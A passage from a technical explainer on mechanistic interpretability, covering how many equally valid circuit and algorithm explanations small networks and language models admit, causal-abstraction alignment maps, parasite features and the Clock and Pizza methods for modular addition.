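Interventions such as the masking test can show whether the model uses a feature. That test showed that stable features as a group affect GPT-2's predictions more than unstable ones, but it masked randomly chosen groups and did not test each stable feature separately. For an unstable feature, the result of an intervention can also depend on which run supplied the feature. In the four-dimensional example, removing one of the original axes sets one coordinate to zero, while removing (½, ½, ½, ½) subtracts the average of the four coordinates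 from each. Removing the whole four-dimensional space has the same effect on the model whichever run supplies the axes.

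## Counting the explanations of a small network that computes XOR

Interventions can test an explanation of a whole computation as well as one of a single feature, and in a very small network researchers can test every candidate explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) did this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* for networks that compute simple logic functions. Their main example is XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. They wanted to know whether only one explanation meets the usual standards in mechanistic interpretability.

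A complete explanation, in their sense, is an algorithm together with the place in the network where each step happens. Two explanations conflict if they have the same goal and simplify the network in the same way, but differ in the algorithm or in where its steps happen. Descriptions of one network at two levels of detail therefore don't conflict.

### Two strategies

In the strategy that Méloux and colleagues call "where-then-what", researchers first look for a circuit that reproduces the network's behaviour. They judge a circuit by its circuit error, the fraction of inputs on which its output differs from the whole network's. They then interpret the circuit by giving each unit a logic gate, such as AND or OR, and a cut-off above which its activation counts as 1. The interpretation is valid if, on every input, each unit's value matches its gate's output for the values of the units feeding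 into it.

The other strategy, "what-then-where", is to start with an algorithm and look for neurons that could hold its intermediate values. The criterion is interchange intervention accuracy, which is how often the network's output matches the algorithm's after corresponding internal values are swapped in both.

A hypothetical network shows how two explanations can both pass. It has two inputs, A and B, and two hidden layers of three units each, like the network in the study's main example.

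- First layer: s = relu(A + B), t = relu(A + B − 1), p = relu(A − B)
- Second layer: g₁ = relu(s − 2t), g₂ = relu(s − 2t − p), g₃ = relu(p)
- Output: y = g₁ + g₂ + g₃, which counts as 1 if it is above ½ and as 0 otherwise

| A | B | s | t | p | g₁ | g₂ | g₃ | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
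| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If we keep only s, t and g₁ and set the other units to zero, the output is still correct on all four inputs. With a cut-off of ½, s is A OR B and t is A AND B, so the circuit computes (A OR B) AND NOT (A AND B). If we instead delete only g₁, the output is also correct on all four inputs, but g₃ is A AND NOT B, g₂ is B AND NOT A, and the last step is OR. Both circuits have zero error, but they use different algorithms.

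This network runs both algorithms and adds the results, so each explanation is true of part of it. A stricter criterion that compared outputs before rounding would reveal this. Both circuits would fail it, because when exactly one input is 1, y is 2 in the whole network but only 1 in either circuit.

### 85 circuits and 159 mappings

A network of this shape has 18 connections, so there are 262,144 ways to keep some and delete the rest, few enough for a computer to check them all. In a network trained to compute XOR perfectly, Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits with zero error. Each circuit had 535.8 valid interpretations on average, for a total of about 45,500 complete explanations. For the second strategy, they tried only the two algorithms they had used for the invented network, and searched every group of neurons for ones that could hold the intermediate values. Both algorithms fitted,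 and the search found 159 mappings with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, even counting only minimal ones, which include no unnecessary neurons.

Some of these explanations barely differ. The paper's appendix lists all 24 interpretations of one circuit from another network of the same size. The circuit has two second-layer units, X and Y. In the first interpretation the output unit computes NOT X, and in the second it computes Y AND NOT X. These two gates give different outputs only when X and Y are both 0, which doesn't happen on any of the four inputs. If we merge all interpretations that give every unit the same value on every input, the 24 become six.

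Those six differ in their cut-offs. One first-layer unit's activation falls as more inputs are 1, so it computes NOT (A AND B) with a low cut-off and NOT (A OR B) with a higher one. The unit s in the invented network has the same ambiguity, since raising its cut-off from ½ to 1½ changes it from OR to AND. The network itself uses the graded values and has no cut-off in its first layer, so probably neither label is more correct.

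The second strategy produced near-duplicates too. For the same appendix network, Méloux and colleagues tried 56 logic formulas and found that four fitted, with 12 mappings between them. Two of the four are

(A OR B) AND NOT (A AND B)

NOT ((A AND B) OR NOT (A OR B))

which are the same formula rewritten by De Morgan's laws. They fit the same neurons with the labels 0 and 1 exchanged. The other two formulas add a redundant step. There is real disagreement about place, however, because either of two first-layer neurons can serve as A OR B.

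### Larger networks, more tasks and noise

Méloux and colleagues then varied the network and its training. Widening the hidden layers from two units to five raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000 with the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. This fits the idea that spare units allow more ways to do the same job. But the number of possible circuits also grows very quickly with width, so the counts don't show that a larger share of candidates passes.

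The number of explanations fell when a single network had to learn several logic gates at once, but multiple explanations remained. Such a network has less spare capacity, and the investigator can check each explanation against more outputs.

Adding random noise to the inputs during training reduced the average number of perfect circuits from 52.3 to 28.6 but raised the average number of interpretations per circuit from 2,270 to 16,400. The total number of interpretations therefore rose, from about 107,000 to 285,000. Noise did not significantly change the number of algorithms or mappings. Networks trained to a very low loss had slightly fewer valid algorithms, but longer training still left multiple explanations.

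The researchers even found several explanations for networks with random weights that happened to compute a logic gate without any training. The only problem is that there are several. An explanation of a random network need not be spurious, because a network that computes XOR does compute it somehow.

### How much the large numbers prove

Many perfect circuits are enlarged versions of others. In the invented network, five of the eight ways to choose which second-layer units to keep give the right answers: g₁ alone, g₁ with either or both of the others, and g₂ with g₃. Only two of these, g₁ alone and g₂ with g₃, are minimal. A total such as 85 includes every enlargement, so it overstates the number of competing explanations. Published circuits in language models can also contain smaller ones. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* reports that for two of the circuits it examined,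 removing a fifth of the connections had little effect on how well they approximated the model.

XOR is also an unusually weak test, because a circuit needs only four correct answers, one for each possible input, to be perfect. Swapping one internal value between two inputs gives 16 combinations, four of which swap an input with itself. A function of eight bits would have 256 inputs and 65,536 combinations. To check a case with richer inputs, Méloux and colleagues examined part of a network trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and found 3,209 circuits. The problem is therefore unlikely to come entirely from XOR's few inputs, but part of a network is easier to reproduce than all of it.

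How units are deleted also matters, because setting a unit to zero can put a network in a state it never reaches in normal use. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, gives an example from Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model that had to choose the right capital city from two options. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the correct answer by 27 per cent, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the selected neurons' activations with their values from other capital questions also had almost no effect. Those activations were nearly constant across questions, so setting them to zero removed a steady signal that later layers relied on. There was no evidence that it removed information about a particular city. A circuit found by deletion can therefore include units that affect the output without carrying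 information about the question.

A stricter investigator would keep only minimal circuits, merge interpretations that differ only in labels or in combinations that never occur, and compare outputs before rounding. These rules would eliminate a large part of the explanations counted, but they wouldn't always leave just one. When either of two identical units is enough on its own, as in the earlier network that multiplied by six, the investigator can't use simplicity to choose between them.

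### The researchers' replies

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, a later paper from the same group, argues that choosing the sparsest circuit does not settle which explanation is right, because many incompatible circuits remained even among those that were both faithful and minimal. The paper accepts simplicity as a legitimate way to narrow the class of explanations, but says researchers should report any such restriction as an assumption, so that readers can tell whether a circuit was chosen because of the evidence or because the restriction excluded the alternatives.

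Another reply is that the criteria are too weak. Méloux and colleagues suggest stronger requirements based on causal abstraction, or combining several complementary criteria. Causal abstraction requires an explanation to match the network under interventions on internal variables, which could separate explanations that agree on every ordinary input. In the appendix example, forcing X and Y both to 0 would distinguish NOT X from Y AND NOT X. But 159 mappings in the second strategy had already passed tests of this kind. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, swapping internal values is a more discriminating test than deleting them, but incompatible explanations can still both score highly.

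Uniqueness may not matter if the purpose of an explanation is to predict or control a network. An engineer who wants to stop the invented network from computing XOR needs to know about both circuits, since disabling g₁ alone changes nothing, but doesn't need to decide which is the real one. Méloux and colleagues think non-uniqueness is a problem if an explanation is supposed to provide understanding. In a later paper, they recommend reporting the whole equivalence class when the evidence doesn't narrow it to one member. That report would be short and informative for the invented network, but a list of 910,000 members would be useless unless someone first merged the trivial variants.

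### Subsets of neurons in language models

Nobody can enumerate every circuit in a language model, but Yavuz enumerated every subset of a small group of neurons. The models had to answer two-step questions, such as "What is the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands?" For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and copied in their activations from a simpler question that asked only for the first step, here the country. This often changed the answer from "Paris" to "France". Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons in three models with one to two billion parameters.

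Copying all 12 activations made the models prefer the intermediate answer for 28 of 32 questions, and copying those of 12 random neurons never did. Usually far fewer than 12 were enough. The smallest sufficient subset had between one and eight neurons, depending on the question and the model. For 17 of the 28 questions, two subsets with no neuron in common were each sufficient. Such separate subsets were more common when the model's initial preference for the right answer was small, occurring in 13 of those 15 questions and 4 of the other 13. Yavuz chose the cutoff for a small preference after seeing some of the results and calls the pattern exploratory.

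It makes sense that more subsets can overturn a less confident answer, since less is needed to change it. But a subset that can overturn an answer is not necessarily a mechanism that produces it. Copying activations from an unrelated two-step question also weakened the correct answer considerably, so part of the effect was general disruption. The result is good reason to doubt that a particular group of neurons is indispensable, but weaker evidence that a model contains several complete circuits for one task.

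*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) supports that stronger conclusion with a theorem that several circuits with little overlap can each reproduce a model's behaviour on a task to within a small error. The proof relies on the number of possible circuits. If three connections contribute 3, 5 and 8 to a score, the third alone gives the same total as the first two together. As the number of connections grows, near-matches like this become unavoidable, and a small difference in the score doesn't change the answer if the model has some margin. The theorem shows that rival circuits exist, but a circuit that matches by numerical coincidence may not correspond to anything an analyst would call an algorithm. The two circuits in the invented network are more worrying because each has a sensible interpretation.

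Other studies find that circuits change with the examples. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared 136 pairs of variants of the same task in three models and found that circuits for one variant often failed on the other. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites work in which different wordings of the same task produced systematically different circuits. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), circuits made of large components overlapped heavily even between different tasks, while circuits made of single neurons were specific to a task but varied between examples.

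Not all of these differences are cases of observational equivalence. If a circuit works on one variant and fails on another, testing has distinguished the two circuits. The model may use different mechanisms for different inputs, in which case the investigator mistook several behaviours for one behaviour with several explanations.

### Instability when the data change

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, studied how much circuits vary when researchers repeat the search. They used three standard language tasks and three models (GPT-2 Small and two billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2). For each, they drew 100 new data sets by sampling with replacement from the original examples, and ran the whole search on each one. They compared the circuits with the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections that two circuits share divided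 by the number that appear in either. For example, two circuits of 20 connections that share 14 have an index of 14/26, or 0.54.

The average index was 0.56, compared with about 0.8 for fresh examples of the same kind or paraphrased prompts. The circuits from resampled data were also the least accurate. They disagreed with the full model on 44 per cent of inputs on average, so many of them were poor explanations rather than equally good ones.

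Some of the variation arises before anyone selects a circuit. In GPT-2 Small, the exact effect of each connection varied between examples, with a standard deviation often about half the mean. The fast approximations that people use for larger models increased this relative variation, and the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. A method that averages these effects and keeps the connections above some threshold can turn small changes in the data into large changes in the circuit.

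The method's settings also mattered. On a task that requires the model to complete a year with a later one, two settings gave circuits of 10 and 28 connections for the instruction-tuned Llama model. The circuits shared only three connections (a Jaccard index of 0.086), so the larger did not contain the smaller. Yet they disagreed with the full model on nearly the same fraction of inputs, 20 and 19 per cent. They look more like true rivals, at least by the standard of circuit error, though neither is perfect and they may fail on different inputs.

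Méloux, Portet and Peyrard point out that this instability doesn't prove non-identifiability, because some of it may come from limited data or crude approximations. They recommend that researchers report how much a circuit changes under resampling, and tentatively suggest requiring an average Jaccard index of at least 0.8 over at least 100 resamples before calling it stable.

Researchers have since tried to make circuits more stable. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* traces why circuits vary across data samples, phrasings and individual examples, and proposes ways to reduce this variation where that is desirable. *Certified Circuits* (2026) runs an existing search method on many random subsets of the data to provide provable guarantees of stability. Stability is useful for replication, but it can't establish that a circuit is the only one. A method that always chose the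 smallest perfect circuit would return s, t and g₁ for the invented network every time, even though the network would still give the right answers with g₁ deleted.

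## Fitting an algorithm to an untrained language model

Méloux and colleagues' 159 mappings for XOR matched an algorithm's variables to groups of whole neurons. In larger networks, a variable may not have its own neurons, so researchers transform the activations into new coordinates before looking for it. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), Sutter, Minder and colleagues proved that if any one-to-one transformation is allowed, a match exists for essentially every algorithm that solves the network's task. They also fitted an algorithm almost perfectly to language models with random weights.

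### One swap on the hierarchical equality task

Sutter and colleagues tested causal abstraction, the matching of a network to an algorithm under interventions, mainly on the hierarchical equality task. Each input has four items, each of them a list of four numbers, and the correct answer is the truth value of

(x₁ = x₂) = (x₃ = x₄)

which is true if both pairs match or neither does. One algorithm for this task first computes p, which is whether the first pair matches, and q, which is whether the second pair does. It then checks whether p and q are equal. An interchange intervention runs the algorithm on a base input but replaces one variable with its value from a source input.

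| | Items | p | q | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | A, B, C, C | false | true | false |
| Source | D, D, E, F | true | false | false |
| Base with p from the source | | true | true | true |

Each input on its own gives false, but the answer after the swap is true, so a network can't pass this test by repeating the answer to either input.

To make the same swap in a network, we need to know where it stores p. Suppose a network computes p and q, writing 1 for true and 0 for false, and stores them in two neurons as h₁ = p + q and h₂ = p − q. Its later layers answer true when h₂ is 0. The base gives the activations (1, −1) and the source gives (1, 1). Copying h₁ from the source changes nothing, and copying h₂ gives (1, 1), which still produces the answer false, so no swap of whole neurons has the same effect as swapping p.

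An alignment map, written φ, translates activations into new coordinates called latent variables. It must be invertible, so that we can translate the result back. Here the map

φ(h₁, h₂) = ((h₁ + h₂)/2, (h₁ − h₂)/2)

recovers p and q. The base becomes (0, 1) and the source becomes (1, 0). Replacing the first coordinate of the base gives (1, 1), which φ⁻¹ turns back into the activations (2, 0). Now h₂ is 0, so the network answers true, as the algorithm requires.

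Interchange intervention accuracy is the success rate over many such swaps. With two possible answers, guessing would score about 50 per cent. Nobody knows the right φ for a real network in advance, so researchers look for it using distributed alignment search, a method from Atticus Geiger and colleagues. The researchers choose which latent variables will stand for p and q, then adjust φ by gradient descent until the swaps give the right answers, keeping the network's weights fixed. If φ also works on swaps held back from training, they usually conclude that the network implements the algorithm.

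### The theorem and its proof

The theorem of Sutter and colleagues is that some alignment map gives perfect accuracy for any network and any algorithm that meet five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, meaning that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. This holds for texts and digital images, though not for lists of arbitrary real numbers.
2. No layer gives two different inputs the same activations.
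3. At every layer, and for every possible answer, some activation vector would make the later layers choose that answer without a tie.
4. The network has room to give each of the algorithm's variables its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

The second assumption almost always holds for transformers with random weights, if we ignore rounding. The third can fail in language models whose vocabulary is much larger than their hidden width, because some tokens may then never have the highest probability. This seems to be rare in practice.

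The proof constructs φ in two steps. First, φ gives every activation that can occur a code in which each coordinate alone identifies the activation. Suppose the base has the code (17, 17, 17) and the source has (42, 42, 42), where the first coordinate stands for p, the second for q, and the third is spare. Swapping p replaces the base's first coordinate with the source's, which produces (42, 17, 17). No input has this code, but we can still tell where each part came from, so we can look up p for input 42 and q for input 17 and compute the algorithm's answer, which is true.

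The second step is to choose the activation vector to which φ⁻¹ maps (42, 17, 17). By the third assumption, some vector makes the network output true. Small changes to that vector don't alter the output, so uncountably many vectors give the same result. Only countably many are already in use, because the swapped values all come from runs on countably many inputs. We can therefore map (42, 17, 17) to an unused vector that gives the right output, and do the same for every other combination. If the algorithm has variables in several layers, we apply the construction one layer at a time.

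In this construction, φ carries out the algorithm's computation, and the network only has to supply an activation for each answer. The fifth assumption covers runs without a swap, where φ⁻¹ undoes φ and the network gives its own answer. Under these tests, the equivalence class contains every algorithm that solves the task and fits inside the network. But the theorem only proves that such a map exists. Sutter and colleagues compare it to extreme overfitting, since φ is in effect an infinite lookup table. It may not be learnable from limited data.

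### Three maps on small networks

To find out what is learnable, they trained networks with three layers of 16 neurons to over 99 per cent accuracy on the equality task, then compared three kinds of map. The identity map leaves the neurons as they are, and a search picks the neurons that stand for each variable. An orthogonal map can rotate or reflect the activations. A reversible residual network, whose steps can be undone exactly, can also bend and stretch the space of activations.

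The identity map generally did worst. With orthogonal maps, the algorithm that computes p and q fitted the third layer much less well than the earlier ones, as in previous work. With reversible-network maps, accuracy was nearly perfect at every layer, so the drop at the third layer may reflect the choice of map rather than where the network stores the two variables. The most complex of these maps reached more than 80 per cent accuracy even on networks with random weights.

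For one algorithm, which copies x₁ forward and does the rest of the task in a single step, accuracy stayed near 50 per cent with all three kinds of map. The theorem implies that a perfect map exists, so Sutter and colleagues tested whether a reversible-network map could fit its own training data. When trained on only 1,000 swaps, it scored above 99 per cent on them. When trained on 1.28 million, it never exceeded 55 per cent, even on the training swaps. They also found no two inputs with identical activations among 1.28 million, so the network had apparently not discarded x₁.

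However, the network had moved inputs with the same p and q very close together. In the third layer, the closest pair that agreed on both variables was about 45 times closer than the closest pair that did not, compared with only about two times closer among the raw inputs. A map that recovers x₁ has to separate these nearly identical points, and the reversible network probably lacked the capacity to do so. The failure of a limited map can therefore suggest that training has compressed a distinction the network doesn't need.

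A further experiment is more worrying, because the researchers knew the right algorithm. Let A, B and C each record whether one of three pairs matches. The task is to compute

(A and B) or (B and C)

which always equals B and (A or C). One algorithm computes "A and B" and "B and C" first, and the other computes B and "A or C" first. Sutter and colleagues trained a network so that swaps in its second layer had the effects that the first algorithm predicts. With identity and orthogonal maps, the first algorithm then scored perfectly at that layer and the second scored about 75 per cent. With reversible-network maps, the difference almost vanished. When they built a network around the second algorithm instead, the wrong algorithm scored about 65 per cent with the simpler maps and 100 per cent with the reversible-network map.

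### Language models that never learn the task

Sutter and colleagues also fitted an algorithm to language models on the indirect object identification task. In this task, a text such as "Anna and Ben went to the shop. Ben gave a coin to" should continue with "Anna". Their algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person named, and it answers with the other person's name. Replacing the variable's value with its value from "Carl and Dora went to the park. Carl gave a ball to" should change the answer for the original text from "Anna" to "Ben". Only the two names count as possible answers, so guessing would again score about 50 per cent.

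The models came from the Pythia family and had 31, 70, 160 or 410 million parameters. Only the two larger models learned the task when trained. Yet reversible-network maps reached essentially perfect accuracy on untrained models of all four sizes. The maps were less accurate on the two smaller models after training than before. The researchers suggest that the activations of these models become concentrated in a few directions late in training, which would make the necessary information harder to extract.

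These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. They are possible because φ has no effect on ordinary runs. An untrained model can give wrong answers on those runs and right answers after swaps, since φ was trained on the swaps. Reporting the model's ordinary accuracy next to its interchange intervention accuracy would show this mismatch, and requiring both to be high would exclude the untrained models. Neither step would help with the network built around "A and B", which solved its task and still matched the wrong algorithm.

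Training made simpler maps sufficient. The model with 410 million parameters began to learn the task at about step 3,000. An eight-layer reversible network gave nearly perfect accuracy from the initial random weights onwards. Maps with one or two layers reached perfect accuracy only later in training. Orthogonal maps came close to that only at the end, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's own performance. We therefore learn little about this model from the existence of an accurate map, and more from how simple such a map can be.

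### Newman, Putnam and Chalmers

Philosophers encountered this problem in the 1920s. In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), Bertrand Russell claimed that we can infer only the physical world's structure from perception, meaning the pattern of relations among its parts. The mathematician Max Newman replied in 1928 that if any relation counts, a collection of things has every structure that its number of members permits. For example, four pebbles form a family if we stipulate that the first is the "parent" of the other three. Knowing the world's structure would then amount to knowing only how many things there are, and Russell conceded the point. The proof above is close to Newman's argument. The map φ corresponds to the stipulated relation, and much of the proof shows that there are enough unused activations.

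Hilary Putnam made a similar argument about computation in *Representation and Reality* (1988). A finite automaton is an abstract machine that moves between a fixed number of states according to a rule. A simple one might alternate between two states, A and B. A rock's exact physical state is always changing and never repeats, so its states over four successive minutes, s₁, s₂, s₃ and s₄, are all different. If we define A as "s₁ or s₃" and B as "s₂ or s₄", the rock has gone through A, B, A, B. Putnam concluded that every ordinary physical object runs every finite automaton that has no inputs. If an automaton has inputs and outputs, he argued, any object with the right outward behaviour runs it, whatever happens inside. This second claim closely resembles the theorem of Sutter and colleagues, in which the network must solve the task but can otherwise work in any way.

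David Chalmers replied in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996) that running an automaton also depends on what would have happened in other circumstances. If the rule is that A leads to B, it must be true that the rock would have moved to B whenever it was in A, including in situations that never arose. Putnam's labels don't guarantee this, because they cover only the states the rock actually passed through.

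This reply fails to defend causal abstraction because interchange interventions already test counterfactual cases. A swap can put the network into a state that no input produces, and the algorithm determines what the answer should be. A network differs from a rock here because its later layers produce an output for every possible activation vector. The proof can therefore extend the labels to states that no input produces by choosing, for each one, a vector that gives the right answer.

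Chalmers recognised that counterfactuals alone were not enough, because a rock with a clock and a dial would satisfy them for any automaton without inputs. He therefore suggested using automata whose states have several components, and requiring a separate part of the physical system for each component. The closest equivalent for a network is the identity map, which gives each variable its own neurons. The theorem doesn't apply to a fixed identity map, so this part of Chalmers's reply does help. But requiring separate neurons would also exclude the network that stores p + q and p − q, even though that network computes both p and q.

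Causal abstraction gives no mathematical reason to prefer neurons to other coordinates. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that if an algorithm abstracts a network, it still does so after a one-to-one change of the network's variables. Any preference for particular coordinates has to come from an assumption about how networks encode information.

### Restrictions, new inputs and controls

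Most researchers assume that networks encode variables linearly, so they allow only orthogonal or other linear maps. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, point out that neuroscientists commonly make the same assumption when they relate brain recordings to computational models. Some critics in neuroscience consider arbitrary linear maps too permissive, and others too restrictive. Geiger, Harding and Icard connect the choice of map to the question of which operations on a network may count as evidence that it implements an algorithm.

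Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no causal variable with a nonlinear representation in a pretrained large language model, although researchers had found such representations in small recurrent networks. Sutter and colleagues think there is strong evidence that some concepts are encoded nonlinearly, and cite a finding that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. The two groups disagree partly about what "linear" means, since Geiger, Harding and Icard describe the same line of work as showing linear features with more than one dimension.

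Another option is to require that φ work on new inputs. In the main experiments with language models, the training and test data shared names but no sentences. When Sutter and colleagues tested on different names, even complex maps failed on the untrained model with 410 million parameters. On the trained model, the reversible-network map still scored perfectly and the orthogonal map scored reasonably well. The maps for the untrained model had apparently depended on the particular names. Testing on new names is therefore useful, but generalisation doesn't always identify the algorithm. In the experiment with A, B and C, the wrong algorithm also had perfect accuracy on unseen swaps.

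Researchers could also penalise a map for its complexity. A similar debate arose over probes, because a powerful enough probe can memorise a property instead of finding it in the activations. Proposals included reporting accuracy at each level of complexity and measuring how much information it takes to describe the probe. Neither method settles whether a linear map with 90 per cent accuracy is better evidence than a two-layer map with 100 per cent, and Sutter and colleagues found no principled way to make this trade-off. They leaned towards a linear account of the Pythia results because the accuracy of orthogonal maps closely matched the model's performance, but they could not justify this formally. Even orthogonal maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself, which suggests that these maps can also learn part of the task.

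Running the same test on untrained networks gives each score a baseline. For the algorithms involving A, B and C, reversible-network maps often scored above 80 per cent on random networks, so a perfect score on a trained network is less impressive than it looks. Subtracting the baseline shows how much training contributes to a fit, but it wouldn't identify which algorithm the training produced if two algorithms score perfectly after training and have similar baselines.

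### Dormant pathways

Linear maps have problems of their own. Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, warned that a swap can succeed by activating a pathway that the network doesn't normally use. Consider a network with one input x, three neurons and an output y:

h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x, y = h₃ + 2h₂

The network outputs x through h₃. h₁ has no effect on the output, and h₂ is dormant, because it could affect the output but is always 0. Suppose we swap only the coordinate (h₁ + h₂)/√2, which lies diagonally between the first two neurons. The base x = 1 has activations (1, 0, 1), and the source x = 5 has (5, 0, 5). After the swap, the base's activations are (3, 2, 1), so y = 1 + 2 × 2 = 5, which matches the source's output. The swap works equally well for any other pair of inputs. This result suggests that the network carries x along the diagonal,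 even though x reaches the output through h₃.

Makelov and colleagues considered such results illusory because they rely on directions that don't affect the output. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) disagreed in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, though Geiger is an author of both papers. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) summarises the reply as arguing that a network may genuinely store a variable in a direction that later layers only partly use. In the equality network above, for example, later layers use only h₂, but φ needs h₁ to distinguish p from q, and the network does compute both. According to Sutter and colleagues (2025), the reply also argued that the supposed illusions may depend on how researchers evaluate the intervention and define causality.

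The swap in the equality network produced (2, 0), which the network also produces when both pairs match, but the swap in the three-neuron network produced (3, 2, 1), which no input can produce. This difference is a reason to check whether swapped activations resemble ordinary ones. Sutter, Yao and colleagues cite related work on "divergent representations", which distinguishes between harmless and harmful departures from normal activations.

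### Linear maps that join unrelated features

The check is not always enough. Sutter, Yao and colleagues describe "parasite features", in which an alignment map uses one direction to distinguish inputs and an unrelated direction to change the output. In their main example, a noun's gender appears to control whether the verb is singular or plural, so that "the man next to the counter" takes "is" and "the woman next to the counter" takes "are", although a competent model has no such rule.

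A linear map can make gender appear to affect a model's choice of verb when the model ignores gender. Let gender g be −1 for masculine nouns and 1 for feminine ones, and let number n be −2 for singular nouns and 2 for plural ones. The model chooses the verb from n alone. The activations (g, n) are (−1, −2) for "man" and (1, −2) for "woman". Take g + n/2 as one latent variable and g as the other. If we copy the first variable from "woman" into "man" and keep g at −1, the first variable rises from −2 to 0, so n must become 2. The result is (−1, 2), the ordinary activation for "men", and the model continues with "are", although gender never affected the verb before the intervention.

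Rotations are less able to do this, because swapping one coordinate after rotating the axes can change n by at most half the difference in g. Here that limit is 1, so n can rise only from −2 to −1, which probably leaves the verb singular. A general linear map can amplify the change as much as necessary. Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove that such maps exist whenever the two directions separate inputs and outputs clearly enough, and they prove a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions.

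Sun and Toneva use linear maps that never lengthen a vector. Applying that limit to both φ and φ⁻¹ would allow only rotations and reflections, which cannot produce the amplification in this example.

In real models, Sutter, Yao and colleagues used a rotation followed by a linear map on two coordinates. On Pythia 1B, swapping gender with this map shifted the odds towards the wrong verb more strongly than rotations did. No researcher would propose a rule linking gender to the verb, so finding one does little harm. Their second case, the carry in addition, is more serious because an interpretability benchmark had proposed it as a plausible step. For 27 + 64, the units add up to 11, so the model should carry a one. Replacing this carry with the value from 18 + 11, where nothing is carried, should lower the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations had failed to produce this effect in Llama 3.1 8B, but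 the slightly more flexible map succeeded.

The researchers then moved activations to many points in the plane that the map had found. Inputs with and without a carry separated along one diagonal, while the answer changed along the other. In the same test on the rule that singular nouns take singular verbs, by contrast, each group of inputs lay in the region that produced its own answer. The model barely relied on the carry plane, even though moving activations within it was enough to control the answer. Removing the plane altogether lowered accuracy on addition only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, compared with an average of 99.12 per cent after removing random planes.

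Language models can compensate for missing components, so the removal test is strong evidence but not proof. The result also doesn't rule out a carry variable in the model. Sutter, Yao and colleagues acknowledge that the model may encode one nonlinearly. Looking for it would require a more flexible map, which would increase the risk of finding another parasite.

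## Networks that compute the same function in different ways

It is hard to tell whether a large language model uses a carry when it adds, but researchers know in much more detail how small networks do a simpler kind of addition, called addition modulo p, which keeps only the remainder after division by p. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 10 + 3 = 1. Researchers often use the prime p = 59, which gives only 59 × 59 = 3,481 possible questions, so they can check every answer. Many networks answer all of them correctly, but researchers disagree about whether these networks use the same method.

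### Clock and Pizza

Nanda, Chan and colleagues found in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) that small transformers trained on addition modulo p place the numbers on circles. With p = 5, the numbers 0 to 4 would sit at 0, 72, 144, 216 and 288 degrees. To add 1 and 3, the network adds their angles, 72 and 216, and gets 288, the angle of 4. For 3 + 4, the angles sum to 504 degrees, which is a full turn plus 144, so the answer is 2.

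The network stores each number as the coordinates of a point, so it has to add the angles α and β indirectly:

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β

For 1 and 3, these formulas give 0.31 and −0.95, the coordinates of 4. The network then scores each candidate answer by the cosine of the angle between it and this point. The right answer scores 1, its two neighbours on the circle score 0.31, and the other two numbers score −0.81.

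With p = 59, neighbours on the circle are only 6 degrees apart, so a wrong answer can score 0.994. Networks therefore use several circles, each with the numbers in a different order. If each number sits 17 places further round than the one before, the numbers just above and below the right answer score only −0.24. Other numbers are then close to the right answer, but they differ from circle to circle, so when the network adds up the scores, the right answer has clearly the highest total.

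Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, called this procedure Clock and described a second one, Pizza. Clock has to multiply the coordinates of one number by those of the other. An attention layer can do this because it multiplies vectors by weights that depend on the input. When Zhong and colleagues fixed the attention weights so that the layer could only add the two vectors, networks learned Pizza.

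Pizza averages the two points. With p = 5, three different pairs add up to 4:

| Pair | Angle of the midpoint | Distance from the centre | Angle doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 144° | 1 | 288° |
| 1 and 3 | 144° | 0.31 | 288° |
| 0 and 4 | 324° | 0.81 | 648°, the same as 288° |

The three midpoints lie on one line through the centre, and doubling any of their angles gives the angle of 4. Each answer has its own line, and the points closest to that line form two opposite slices of the pizza.

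A network can double an angle without multiplying, because |cos t| − |sin t| is roughly cos 2t. At t = 144 degrees, the approximation gives 0.22 and the exact value of cos 2t is 0.31. A similar formula approximates sin 2t. ReLU units can compute the absolute values, since |z| = relu(z) + relu(−z).

Pizza's scores are the Clock scores multiplied by |cos((α − β)/2)|, the midpoint's distance from the centre. For 2 + 2, the right answer scores 1 and its neighbours score 0.31. For 1 + 3, these scores fall to 0.31 and 0.10. Pizza is therefore unreliable when the two numbers are almost opposite each other on the circle. Several circles help because numbers that are opposite on one circle may be close together on another. When Zhong and colleagues reduced a Pizza network to one circle, its accuracy was 32.8 per cent, and with three circles it was 91.4 per cent.

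### The tests that told them apart

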